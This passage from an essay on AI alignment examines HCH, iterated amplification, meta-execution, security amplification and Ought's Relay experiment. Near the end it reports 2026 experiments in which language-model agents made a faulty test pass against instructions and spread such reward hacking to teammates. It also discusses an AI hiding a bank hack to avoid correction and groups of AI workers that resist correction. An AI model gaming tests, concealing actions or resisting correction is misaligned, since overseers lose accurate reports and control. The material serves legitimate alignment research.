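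One respondent objected that these problems make HCH inefficient but not incapable. It could spend more than 99% of its effort guarding against mistakes. The person at the top could pass the whole question to something like a scientific community, with rival teams and critics, and any worker could check the original wording. Wentworth answered that an observer watching such a system can't tell which questions it has failed to ask without already knowing them. The respondent conceded that iterated amplification is harder to defend than HCH, because it lacks the resources for such elaborate structures.

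Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that economic theories attribute most of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting interests, and asked why shared values and unlimited free labour would not be enough to remove it. An example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic suggests an answer. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them was allowed to do. Most of the negotiation stopped when they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. As Wentworth says, people who trust one another and want much the same thing can still struggle to exchange what they know. A single number can solve the problem once someone has thought of the right one.

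Failures of real organisations are weak evidence about HCH, because no company can copy its best employee a million times or rerun a department from scratch. They are stronger evidence against iterated amplification, in which real people have to work out how to divide the tasks.

### Checking a proof in pieces and finding it in pieces

Mathematics is the clearest test of Christiano's claim that people can divide anything they can formalise. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes every definition and step in a form that a computer can check. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, later proofs can use its statement without repeating its proof. A worker checking a lemma needs only its statement, its proof, and the definitions and earlier results it uses, and can report the outcome in one bit. Thousands of workers who knew nothing about the subject could check a long proof this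 way.

By late 2026, AI systems were producing many such proofs, which support Christiano's claim as far as checking goes. A formal proof divides into small pieces even when the result is new and few mathematicians could follow the whole argument.

These proofs are not evidence that workers who each know very little could have found them, because the AI systems had learned a great deal of mathematics in training, while the workers in both thought experiments have one day to learn it.

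Christiano suspected in 2016 that judging arguments is only superficially easier than producing them, because a group that can judge arguments can build them together much more easily. In the 2018 discussion he suggested that search could replace a flash of insight, with some workers proposing solutions, at random if necessary, and others testing them. Blind search is hopeless for proofs, because 50 symbols can form about 10^1,699 different texts of 1,000 characters, so the proposals have to be good guesses.

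Iterated amplification is meant to acquire good guesses gradually, by training a model on small problems that search can solve and then using it on larger ones. This may work well, but the model then holds knowledge that none of the one-day workers has. Christiano noted that a strong search may also find a proposal that fools the workers who test it. Lean's fixed rules protect well against false proofs, but there is no comparable test for whether a paragraph in a textbook explains its subject well.

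When people divide up work on a proof, someone who understands the whole proof has usually drawn up the plan. In late 2023, the mathematician Terence Tao and volunteers translated a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem about sets of sums, into the proof assistant Lean in about three weeks. A public outline divided the proof into small lemmas, and a volunteer could take one without understanding the others. Tao and three colleagues had already found the proof, so they knew which lemmas to put in the outline. People who each work for one day on a relativity textbook would also need an outline, but none of them would know enough to write it.

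## Trees of questions with pointers to stored data

An outline, like a hint, helps only if its author can guess what later workers will need. In the second scheme of his 2016 sketch, Christiano lets the later worker ask instead. This worker, whom he calls the leader, can create fresh copies of herself and question them before she answers. She can also copy an assistant who has already taken in something useful. The hint scheme is a special case in which the leader creates one assistant and asks her for a useful hint.

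### Questions in place of hints

A worker who needs one entry from another worker's table of a million yes-or-no entries can get it by exchanging 21 bits, 20 for the question and one for the reply. A note written before the question is known would have to contain the whole table.

The questions and replies together stay shorter than the table until she needs about 48,000 entries. She would run out of time well before that, since fifteen minutes allows only 180 questions at five seconds each.

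A question can also depend on an earlier answer. Suppose each of the million entries names another entry, and the worker must follow ten of these links from a given starting point. Each question and each answer takes 20 bits, so following all ten links takes 400 bits. A hint-writer who didn't know the starting point would have to list where every possible starting point leads, which could take 20 million bits.

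Questions reduce communication when the asker can tell which small part of the other worker's information she needs, but they save little when two workers want to know whether their long private lists share an item.

This scheme mainly loosens one of the four limits, the message budget. Messages don't get longer, but the leader receives many of them and chooses what each is about. She still has to read every reply and spell out in her questions any data her assistants need. Only she can create assistants, so there can't be more workers than she has time to consult.

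### A hundred thousand workers behind ten replies

Christiano's third scheme removes that last restriction by letting every assistant create assistants of her own. In the version Ought describes, the person at the top starts with a budget of n calls to other workers. She gives each sub-question a share of the budget and gets back any unused calls.

Suppose a tree has five levels below the top worker, every worker above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions, and every reply is a 300-word note of 2,000 bits. The bottom level has 100,000 workers, and the whole tree has 111,111. The top worker reads ten replies, which total 3,000 words, or 20,000 bits. At 250 words a minute, this takes her twelve minutes and leaves her three minutes to ask her questions and write an answer. A sixth level would add a million workers, but she would still read only 3,000 words.

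The cut around each of her ten branches is as narrow as before. The 10,000 bottom workers in a branch write 20 million bits between them, and the branch reports in 2,000 bits. The tree works well if very little of what the branch finds matters for the question it received.

Christiano and colleagues included a small case of this kind among their test tasks. A table gives each string of six binary digits a value of −1, 0 or 1, and a question might be to find the sum of the values of all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. The decomposition procedure creates two subquestions, one with the first star replaced by 0 and the other with it replaced by 1, and adds their answers. A question fits in ten bits and an answer in eight, however many entries the sum covers.

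Sums are easy because each branch only has to report one number, but finding a middle value is harder. Suppose each of the 100,000 bottom workers holds a number between 1 and 1,000,000, and the top worker wants the 50,000th smallest. If each branch sends a single report without knowing what the other branches hold, the report has to identify all 10,000 of the branch's numbers, because any of them could be the answer. That takes about 81,000 bits, forty times what a reply can hold.

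With questions, the top worker can find the answer without seeing the numbers. She asks each branch how many of its numbers are 500,000 or lower, then adds up the ten counts to learn which half of the range contains the answer. Each further round halves the range, so twenty rounds are enough. A question takes 20 bits and a count takes 14, so over the twenty rounds she exchanges only 680 bits with each branch. If every round uses fresh workers, about 2.2 million people take part.

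Ought starts from a thought experiment in which assistants reply instantly, but real assistants take time. If the top worker's fifteen minutes kept running while she waited, the whole tree would have to finish within them. If her clock stopped, she would get extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new person take over her workspace, the written record of her question and the exchanges so far, when a reply arrives. The new person has none of the thoughts she left unwritten, so in a tree of real people every workspace contains a hint chain, with the written record as the hint.

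### An address in place of the data

Adding more workers still doesn't help sort a list of a million items, because the list is too long for any message. With a pointer, the question can be as short as "Sort #1", where #1 points to a list in storage. A worker can open a pointer to see what it stands for, or pass it on unopened. When she opens a pointer to a long list, she sees the first item and another pointer to the rest.

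Workers can then sort the list while each reads very little of it. A worker asks others to split the list in two and sort each half, and gets back two labels. To merge the halves, a worker opens the first item of each, puts the smaller one first, and asks someone else to merge what remains. No worker compares more than two items, and sorting the million items takes at most about 19 million comparisons. The final reply is a label for the sorted list, so replies can stand for large amounts of data too.

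An ordinary address grows slowly with storage, from 20 bits for a million places to 40 bits for a trillion. The labels that workers see don't have to grow, because "#1" can mean different things in different workspaces. Software keeps track of what each label refers to. Similarly, a book's next-page and previous-page arrows lead to different pages depending on the current page. Meta-execution, a later scheme of Christiano's, hides even the question behind pointers.

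Pointers let a worker look up what a message leaves out, so they relax the limit on access to the input without conflicting with the communication bound. Storing both lists makes the problem of the two workers with long lists easy to divide. If each list is a row of a million tick-boxes, a million workers can compare one position each and answer yes or no, and the workers above them only need to report whether anyone below said yes. But a worker learns nothing from a pointer until she opens it, and what she opens counts towards her reading limit.

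Leaving pointers unopened also saves work. To find the length of list #1, a worker can ask whether the list is empty and, if it isn't, ask for the length of the rest and add one. She would take the same steps for any list. Ought points out that a system can therefore save the choices she makes before opening a pointer and reuse them whatever data it points to.

In Christiano's third scheme, the pointers refer to other workers. A million workers can serve as a list if each remembers one item and the next worker's ID, and a message can refer to the whole list by giving the first worker's ID. His fourth scheme instead gives workers a large external memory that they can run programs on, much as language-model agents do with files. The original question is stored in this memory, and the leader is told only its location. She can then ask an assistant whether a particular stretch of memory differs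 from random bytes, without copying any of it into her message.

A program can do in a moment what would otherwise take a million workers, such as counting the ticks in a table. The leader can also submit a program's output as her answer, even if it is too long for her to read. The reading limit still applies to the program and to any results a worker looks at, and someone still has to know which program to write.

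### Going back to the same worker

In the simplest version of HCH, later called weak HCH, an assistant disappears after one reply. If the reply is unclear, the asker has to start over with a new assistant. In strong HCH, the asker can send the same assistant a follow-up question or give another worker a pointer to that assistant.

In Ought's notation, creating an assistant returns a pointer, @1. A message to @1 returns a reply and a second pointer, @2, which refers to the assistant after that exchange. The assistant remembers the first question if a follow-up is sent to @2, but not if it is sent to @1, which still refers to her before she received any messages. The asker can reuse either pointer any number of times to try different follow-ups from the same starting point.

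A follow-up can be very short because the other worker already knows the context. If an assistant has spent ten minutes reading a 2,500-word report on a planned railway, she can understand "Which of these costs is least certain?" without further explanation. A new assistant could use a pointer to find the report, but she would need another ten minutes to read it.

Follow-ups also loosen the reading limit if the assistant keeps everything she has learned. She could answer one after another and in effect work on a problem for years, which defeats the purpose of short shifts. Real people also can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought would have a different person answer each follow-up from the written record. The reading limit then applies again, because a record of 3,750 words takes a whole fifteen-minute shift to read.

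### What the trees can compute

With pointers, both a tree of questions and a hint chain can run any program a computer can run, given enough workers and storage. Ought's argument uses a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any computer while reading and rewriting only one cell of its tape at each step. If the tape is stored as a list with links in both directions, a worker can carry out one step knowing only the machine's current state and a pointer to the current cell. Without pointers, each note in a hint chain has to contain everything the machine has written.

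Without pointers, the problems a tree can solve depend on its depth. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) treat the human as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. They equate amplification with trees whose depth is also polynomial. Such trees can solve the problems in PSPACE, as can hint chains with seven-bit notes if the workers have the input and a count.

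Counting the primes below 2^100 shows how much such a tree can do with short messages and how many workers it may need. A worker given a range of numbers asks how many primes are in each half and adds the two replies. A worker at the bottom tests a single number. The tree is 100 levels deep, and no question needs more than about 200 bits, but the bottom level has 2^100 workers, or about 10^30.

Irving and colleagues use the same problem to explain debate, their proposal in which two AI agents argue before a human judge. One debater states the number of primes in each half, the other picks a half and says its count is wrong, and they continue within that half. After about 100 rounds, the judge tests one number. The judge follows only one path through the tree, but this works only if the debaters can find the right path, which may require knowing the results of all the other paths.

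In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared a range of proposals in this way. His first proof for weak HCH reached PSPACE. Each worker carried out one step of a computation and put the computation's entire memory into the next question, so the memory had to fit in a message. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, written with help from Sam Eisenstat, he raised the result to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A computation that runs for exponentially many steps can fill an exponentially large memory, which is too large to fit in a message.

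Hubinger's workers answer small questions about the machine instead of sending its whole memory. A worker may be asked what state the machine was in at step i and which symbol it was reading, or which symbol was j cells away from that position at step i. Each answer follows from a few answers about step i − 1, so the worker asks her assistants for those, and they do the same, back to step 0. Both i and j can be astronomically large and still take few digits to write. A large working state therefore doesn't always require large messages, because workers can recompute any piece of it when asked.

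The drawback is that the number of workers grows exponentially with the number of steps if nobody saves any answers. Each question about one step leads to at least two about the step before, so a computation of only 1,000 steps would take more than 10^300 workers. At most about a million of their questions would be different, so a system that saved every answer would need only that many workers. But the saved answers would form a large shared memory that records the history of the tape.

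Hubinger's proofs give lower bounds on what each scheme can do. For trees without pointers, counting the possible questions also gives an upper bound, provided the workers follow fixed rules. If no question is longer than b bits, there are fewer than 2^(b+1) possible questions, and a computer could compute and store the answer to each one. When b is polynomial in the length of the original question, this takes exponential time, so weak HCH can't solve problems outside EXP. This limit hardly matters for real trees, since there are about 10^602 possible questions of up to 2,000 bits.

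Strong HCH reaches R, the class of problems that a computer can decide in finite time. Pointers make this possible because they let short questions refer to data of any length. Elsewhere in Hubinger's list, a model that simply imitates a human reaches P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and debate reaches PSPACE. Debate in which one side can question separate copies of the other reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions take at most exponential time to check.

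### Perfect workers with unlimited time

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies. In their model, the judge never makes a mistake and the AI agents have unlimited computing power. Hubinger similarly assumes that the human reliably solves every problem in P and that training produces an optimal model. No machine can solve the hardest problems in EXP in polynomial time, so a trained model that answers quickly could match the full tree only on easier problems.

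A polynomial-time worker can also read far more than a person can in one shift. If a question takes 10,000 bits to state, a worker whose reading grows with the square of that length may read 100 million bits, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 250 words a minute. The theorems therefore don't cover workers limited to fifteen minutes and 300-word messages, although the prime-counting tree happens to stay within those limits.

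Errors are a more immediate problem. In the shuffle task of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. If each of the 111,111 workers in the five-level tree makes a mistake one time in 1,000, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is about one in 10^48. In practice, a careful worker will catch some bad replies. The procedure in the experiments returned a question mark when the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive.

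Repetition can control random errors. Suppose every sub-question goes to three assistants, each with her own tree below her, and a program passes on the answer that at least two of them give. With the same rate of mistakes, the chance of a wrong answer stays close to one in 1,000 however deep the tree is. But the five-level tree then needs 24.3 million bottom workers instead of 100,000. The method also requires answers that a program can compare and mistakes that are independent. Three copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Ought concluded that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability, but left open how.

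### A judgment that takes too long to read

Christiano's 2016 sketch also includes a task that no arrangement of short-lived workers can do. He imagines that his brain encodes a random function. Someone gives him a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and at the end he can say whether the function's value for that string is 0 or 1. The only way to find the value is to ask him.

If each copy of him works for fifteen minutes, no copy can take in more than 900 digits. The workers then can't evaluate the function on a string of 901 digits, even if the string is in storage, where every worker can open any part of it. Evaluating any number of shorter strings doesn't help, because the function is random and its values for them reveal nothing about its value for this one. The workers can run any program, but nobody has one for this function.

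Human judgment isn't random, so a person's judgments of short pieces usually reveal something about the whole. The example is an extreme case of a skill that someone can apply only after taking in everything at once and can't explain to anyone else. An editor's sense that a long novel loses focus might depend partly on such a skill, or she might be able to trace it to particular chapters that other people could check.

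Christiano thought the importance of such a limit depends on what the function contains. If it contains only random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it contains details of what a person values, he thought a system could manage for a while with a rough understanding, enough to avoid terrible outcomes and leave people in control. The limit matters most if the function contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that knowledge might lose to a competitor that has it.

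## An overseer who may read only a few words at a time

Some designs deliberately restrict workers' reading much more than a fifteen-minute time limit does. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed showing each worker so little that people could search the possible inputs for dangerous ones in advance.

Christiano was worried about inputs that turn a worker against the group. He calls a worker corrigible if she cooperates with the person she is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Such a worker might still lapse at random, perhaps one day in a million, and a group can guard against that by comparing several workers' answers. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes her stop cooperating every time, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Ten copies of her who read the same argument would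 all become saboteurs, and each could pass the argument on. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

### A hundred million possible inputs

He begins his argument that this is possible with a measure of complexity. He imagines using any well-meaning strategy he might think of to pick questions at random. If a question comes up with probability µ, its complexity is −log µ. With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in 100 million draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. At most 100 million questions can come up at least that often, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

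Workers should then be able to answer a complex question by splitting it into simpler ones. Half the time, Christiano's random procedure picks a question and then picks one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. Suppose every question leads to 16 sub-questions, and one sub-question can come from m different questions, each with probability µ. The procedure picks that sub-question with probability at least m × µ × ½ × 1/16, or mµ/32, so the sub-question is simpler than the questions it came from if m is greater than 32. This means it has to leave out more than five bits of information about the original question. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or many other things.

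If workers keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one worker, no worker ever reads an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex, and groups built out of groups should be harder still to attack. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped for a better one. The argument also requires that the simplest questions, which nobody can split further, are all safe.

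People could test that directly. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds would write about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would need about fifty years to write 100 million (10^8). But Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions would contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30, and he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

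William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that this overseer is very different from the one most readers had in mind, which he calls a high-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as she can, and mainly needs to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to her assistants' replies as well as to the question. She can pass on pointers to other material without opening them.

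Saunders estimates that the range from 10^8 to 10^30 possible inputs corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of an image with 16 shades of grey. These word counts assume very predictable text. If a 300-word hint carries 2,000 bits, the range is 4 to 15 words. If each word can be any of 10,000, in any order, the range is 2 to 7 words.

An overseer who reads only a few words at a time has so few possible inputs that someone could record her response to each one and replace her with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many uses of a lookup table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Christiano hoped that a system could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by using some table of simple questions and answers enough times. No entry in the table would involve any understanding of the whole task,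 so Yudkowsky's dilemma about workers who act as parts of a machine applies especially strongly here.

### Reading a sentence that nobody sees whole

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for splitting up the reading. A message consists of text and pointers to other messages or to workers. The first worker sees something like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" She can open a pointer, create a worker, send a message or reply. Each message she opens or sends uses one unit of the task's shared budget, which might start at a billion.

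Suppose, to use Christiano's example, that a worker fails badly whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and that an attacker puts this phrase in the input. The first worker doesn't open [blue], the pointer to the input. She asks others to split it into words and gets back a pointer for each word. One worker opens the pointer to "solitaire" and can then answer questions about that word, such as whether it names a game. Others use pointers to represent the sentence as the claim that [x] is not doing [w]. Together they can work out what the sentence claims, although nobody has read the three words together.

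The workers may still produce the phrase, for example by guessing how a half-read sentence ends. They don't know which phrase to avoid, but they can choose their wording partly at random so that an attacker can't easily steer them to it. The attacker then has to create a situation in which they are likely to write it despite the randomness. Splitting every message into single words would be very slow, so Christiano would split them in stages over several rounds of training. One round might split a thousand-word message into sentences, and another split sentences into words.

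A misleading argument is harder to break into parts than a phrase, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Workers could ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], then judge the record of those answers instead of the argument. Christiano could not rule out an argument that would convince the workers at every level, first directly, then as a list of steps, then as an account of how they had judged the steps. He wasn't sure whether such an argument would count as an attack. In a later note he wrote that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

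### Skills that need the whole sentence

Wei Dai gave an example of a skill that an overseer loses by seeing only a few words at a time. A translator who learned French from many examples may be unable to explain how she translates, and can use her skill only by reading a sentence and seeing what English comes to mind. At the rate used for hints, a 20-word sentence carries about 130 bits, which is too much even for an overseer with 10^30 possible inputs (about 100 bits).

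Christiano proposed splitting the task anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

His random function shows why further rounds can't bring back such a skill. Short-lived workers can't evaluate the function on a string too long for any of them to read. If nobody can read more than N digits, amplification combines a system limited to N digits with a person who has the same limit, and distillation only imitates the combination. No number of rounds will therefore let the system evaluate the function on a string of N + 1 digits. N was 900 for a worker with fifteen minutes, but it is about 26 for an overseer with 100 million possible inputs.

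French is much more regular than a random function, so dictionaries and grammar rules would recover part of the translator's skill. The rest would be lost, so a rival system that reads whole sentences will translate better. This is a mild case of a kind of loss that Christiano considered serious.

A commenter on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest for arguments that his approach would fail, similarly complained that it seemed odd for a system meant to match other AI systems to lose to a version of itself that splits tasks less finely. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and that copying skills from people raised separate problems. The system could also learn to consult human translators, but then it would have to weigh their help against the risk that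 they would mislead it.

Wei Dai's winning entry in the same contest argued that helpfulness may be a skill like translation. To help someone, a worker has to guess what an ambiguous request means, picture what the person would object to, and balance those considerations. If she can't explain how she does this, the skill is lost when the task is split. The overseer would then take requests too literally and not notice her mistakes. Learning these skills from people outside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because an adviser who sees the whole situation might be corrupted by it, and one who sees only small pieces can't apply everything she knows.

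Christiano replied that a corrigible system can still make mistakes. If someone asks an AI to make money and it hacks a bank without telling them because it doesn't know they would object, Christiano counts that as incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. He hoped for a small set of reasoning skills that would never produce incorrigible behaviour and would get better at understanding people as the system grew. Wei Dai acknowledged that he had read more into "corrigible" than Christiano now meant. Christiano's reply makes the goal easier to reach but doesn't explain how such a system learns what people mean in the first place.

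Some skills may be easier to divide among limited workers than they seem. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters describe an image to a judge who can't see it. One might say that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and concluded that workers could probably classify the image by following such claims in reverse, from pixels up to the cat. But his debaters could see the whole image when they chose which features to mention, while workers who each see a few pixels would have to search for those features.

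### Safe workers in an unsafe group

Another prize went to Eric Langlois, who argued that a group can be vulnerable even when no member is. Workers with pointers can run any program, so an attacker might write an input that leads them to run one he has chosen. Each worker would see only a harmless-looking step. Hackers use a similar technique on ordinary software, called return-oriented programming, in which they make a program run fragments of its existing code in an order that does what they want. Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

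Saunders added that narrow views could make such an attack harder to notice. Someone who read the whole input might see that it was a disguised program, but a worker who sees only three words has little chance of noticing. The design might therefore make each worker safer but the group as a whole less safe.

Christiano had already conceded that corrigible workers can form an incorrigible group. One worker might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values. Another might ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the system pursue an approximate copy of the user's values. The system could then resist correction if doing so served that copy better. Christiano later suggested asking what the system should do given that the description is only its best guess about the user. A worker answering that question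 has a reason to check with the user and can reject any plan that would stop the user from intervening. This works only if people know which questions are dangerous, and Christiano thought that would take progress on the theory of corrigibility.

Another danger was patterns that grow stronger as they spread through the group. He thought that applying security amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably deal with them, but said the tools to analyse this were missing.

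Another objection is that a low-bandwidth overseer may not be competitive with other systems. One researcher thought this likely in a later discussion of training methods, and preferred to let workers read more and filter out strange inputs. Christiano gave about even odds that, if amplification worked well, it would rely on a small set of reasoning steps that people understood rather than a messy set learned from humans.

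Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he had distinguished the two kinds of overseer. High-bandwidth oversight looks workable with people's existing skills, but one corrupted worker can corrupt the rest. Low-bandwidth oversight addresses that problem, but people first have to work out how to split hard tasks, including philosophical ones, into tiny pieces. He warned that people can easily judge the plan by how natural the high-bandwidth version seems, then count Christiano's confidence in its favor, though that confidence was mostly about the low-bandwidth version.

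### How cheating spreads between agents

In 2018 there were no large groups of capable AI workers, so nobody could observe corruption spreading through one. Teams of language-model agents now make that possible. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the first appearance of bad conduct from its spread, which requires another agent to see the conduct and adopt it. A narrow channel can reduce how much bad conduct agents see, but whether they adopt what they see depends on the agents.

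*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this, 17 in all, covering 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if its code made the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

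Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' latest code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most models showed the effect to some degree, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

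Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. The others saw only the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planting to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some evidence suggests that narrower channels slow the spread of cheating. After solving one problem with an accepted cheat in view, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the team's file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated when the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% when it had not. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could be chance.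 But the notes had no fixed length, and the experiment doesn't show whether their brevity or the fresh start reduced the effect.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one test, the first agent to hold such an idea could message only one teammate, who could message everyone else. The ideas spread much less than when the first agent could message the whole team directly. In other tests, agents lost their memory between conversations, but the ideas survived because agents had written them into files they later reread. Keeping sessions short therefore gives little protection if the notes passed between sessions contain the same ideas.

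Short messages can also do harm when an agent works alone. Vaid found that 30 of 68 solo agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team file and no such sentence. The sentence would fit within the 38 words at the top of Saunders's range, so a length limit alone would not have blocked it. Christiano's search for dangerous inputs probably would have caught it, since the sentence led to cheating almost half the time.

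Short messages can also leave out context that protects the reader. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did when a teammate had also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and only 2 did after two warnings. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label. A "rejected" label gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file still cheated.

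## People who solve problems in ten-minute shifts

The agents in Vaid's experiments had no trouble reading what their teammates had left for them, but people who took over one another's unfinished work in an earlier experiment often ran out of time to read it. Ought ran that experiment from September to November 2018 as a game called Relay, a version of the hint chain for volunteers. Programmers took turns working on one puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need some code to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

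The first player received only the puzzle. After ten minutes she had to stop, and a new player took over her notes in a shared Google document and her code in an online editor. The game ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm at once. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone.

Players could write notes and code of any length. Relay's only limit was the time each player had to read, think and write.

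### Four puzzles out of forty

At the time, Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work. The organisers' later write-up gives 103 players and 48 hours. The players solved four puzzles.

On average, each puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes. Many solo players would have needed about as long, so some of the 36 unsolved puzzles may have had too few turns. But one person would have needed between 13 and 60 hours to work through all 40, and Relay participants solved only four in 47 hours.

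The organisers did not rigorously compare Relay with people working alone. They concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on puzzles of this kind. Players also differed widely in skill, and according to Ought, some could not have solved the puzzles even without handovers.

Several chains did make progress. A puzzle called Prize Strings took only three turns, with each player building on the previous one's work. Seven people made good progress on another, Empty Chairs. After 13 turns on A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by one in the eighth decimal place, so the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

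### Ten minutes of reading

One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried. At 300 words a page, it would take about twelve minutes to read, longer than a ten-minute turn. In a few cases, players spent the whole turn reading the puzzle and the notes, then left without adding anything.

The notes also often lacked a clear next step, so a newcomer had to understand the whole puzzle before choosing what to do. The same participant made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained task. In one puzzle, earlier players had worked out that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. The request fits in one line, and later players can use the finished test without reading its code.

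Bugs were harder to isolate. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on the puzzle Pandigital Step Numbers. They had to count the numbers below 10^40 that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program used ten flags to record which digits a number contained, and one faulty line left the first digit unflagged. The error was still there when the last player stopped. To find it by reading, a player had to understand the puzzle, the method and the code within one turn.

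A small test could have exposed the error. The only such number with ten digits or fewer is 9,876,543,210. Its only 9 is the first digit, so a program that doesn't flag the first digit would count none. Ought recommended testing parts of a solution and keeping lists that separated tasks ready to start from tasks still too vague. It also advised players to spend some of their turn simplifying what the next player would see. Most people needed several turns to get used to this because they began by trying to solve as much as they could themselves.

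A participant gave John Wentworth a bleaker account. People kept repeating one another's work, and then one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that the fifth player on a 45-minute puzzle would just work out the method from the problem statement and leave later players to program it. If some of the four successes happened this way, they are weak evidence that the players managed to pass work on to one another.

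### What a small trial can test

Ought described its experiments as exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against splitting up hard thinking. Ben Goldhaber, who led Relay, later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software had caused the poor results. He didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

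In the same period, Ought tested trees of questions with groups of seven to ten people. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought suspected that the rush made the task unnecessarily hard, and came to prefer limits on how much a worker can read and write. It suggested 400 characters, or about 500 bits.

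Wentworth thinks Relay confirms what companies already show about dividing work. Shah thinks trials like Relay reveal little about the systems that iterated amplification is meant to produce. If each worker asks two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2^100 (10^30) workers. A group of that size could use methods close to brute force, which no human team is large enough to use. Copies of one model also need to learn how to work together only once, while every new volunteer has to learn it separately. Shah did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises by splitting them up, even if the approach eventually works for AI.

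Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any idea by supposing that things change at a vastly larger scale. Shah's argument weakens Relay as evidence against very large trees, but it also means that success in a small trial would be weak evidence for them. More workers would not have given the player with ten pages of notes any more time to read them. The effect of practice would be easier to test, since a fixed team could play hundreds of games. Ought began experiments with fixed teams to deal with these problems, but later stopped working on Relay.

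### Learners who pass on a few bits

Relay's players could write as much as they liked, so the game could not show what happens as messages get shorter. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) studied this with a mathematical model in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*. They asked whether small differences in the ability to communicate could explain why humans accumulate so much more knowledge over generations than other animals do.

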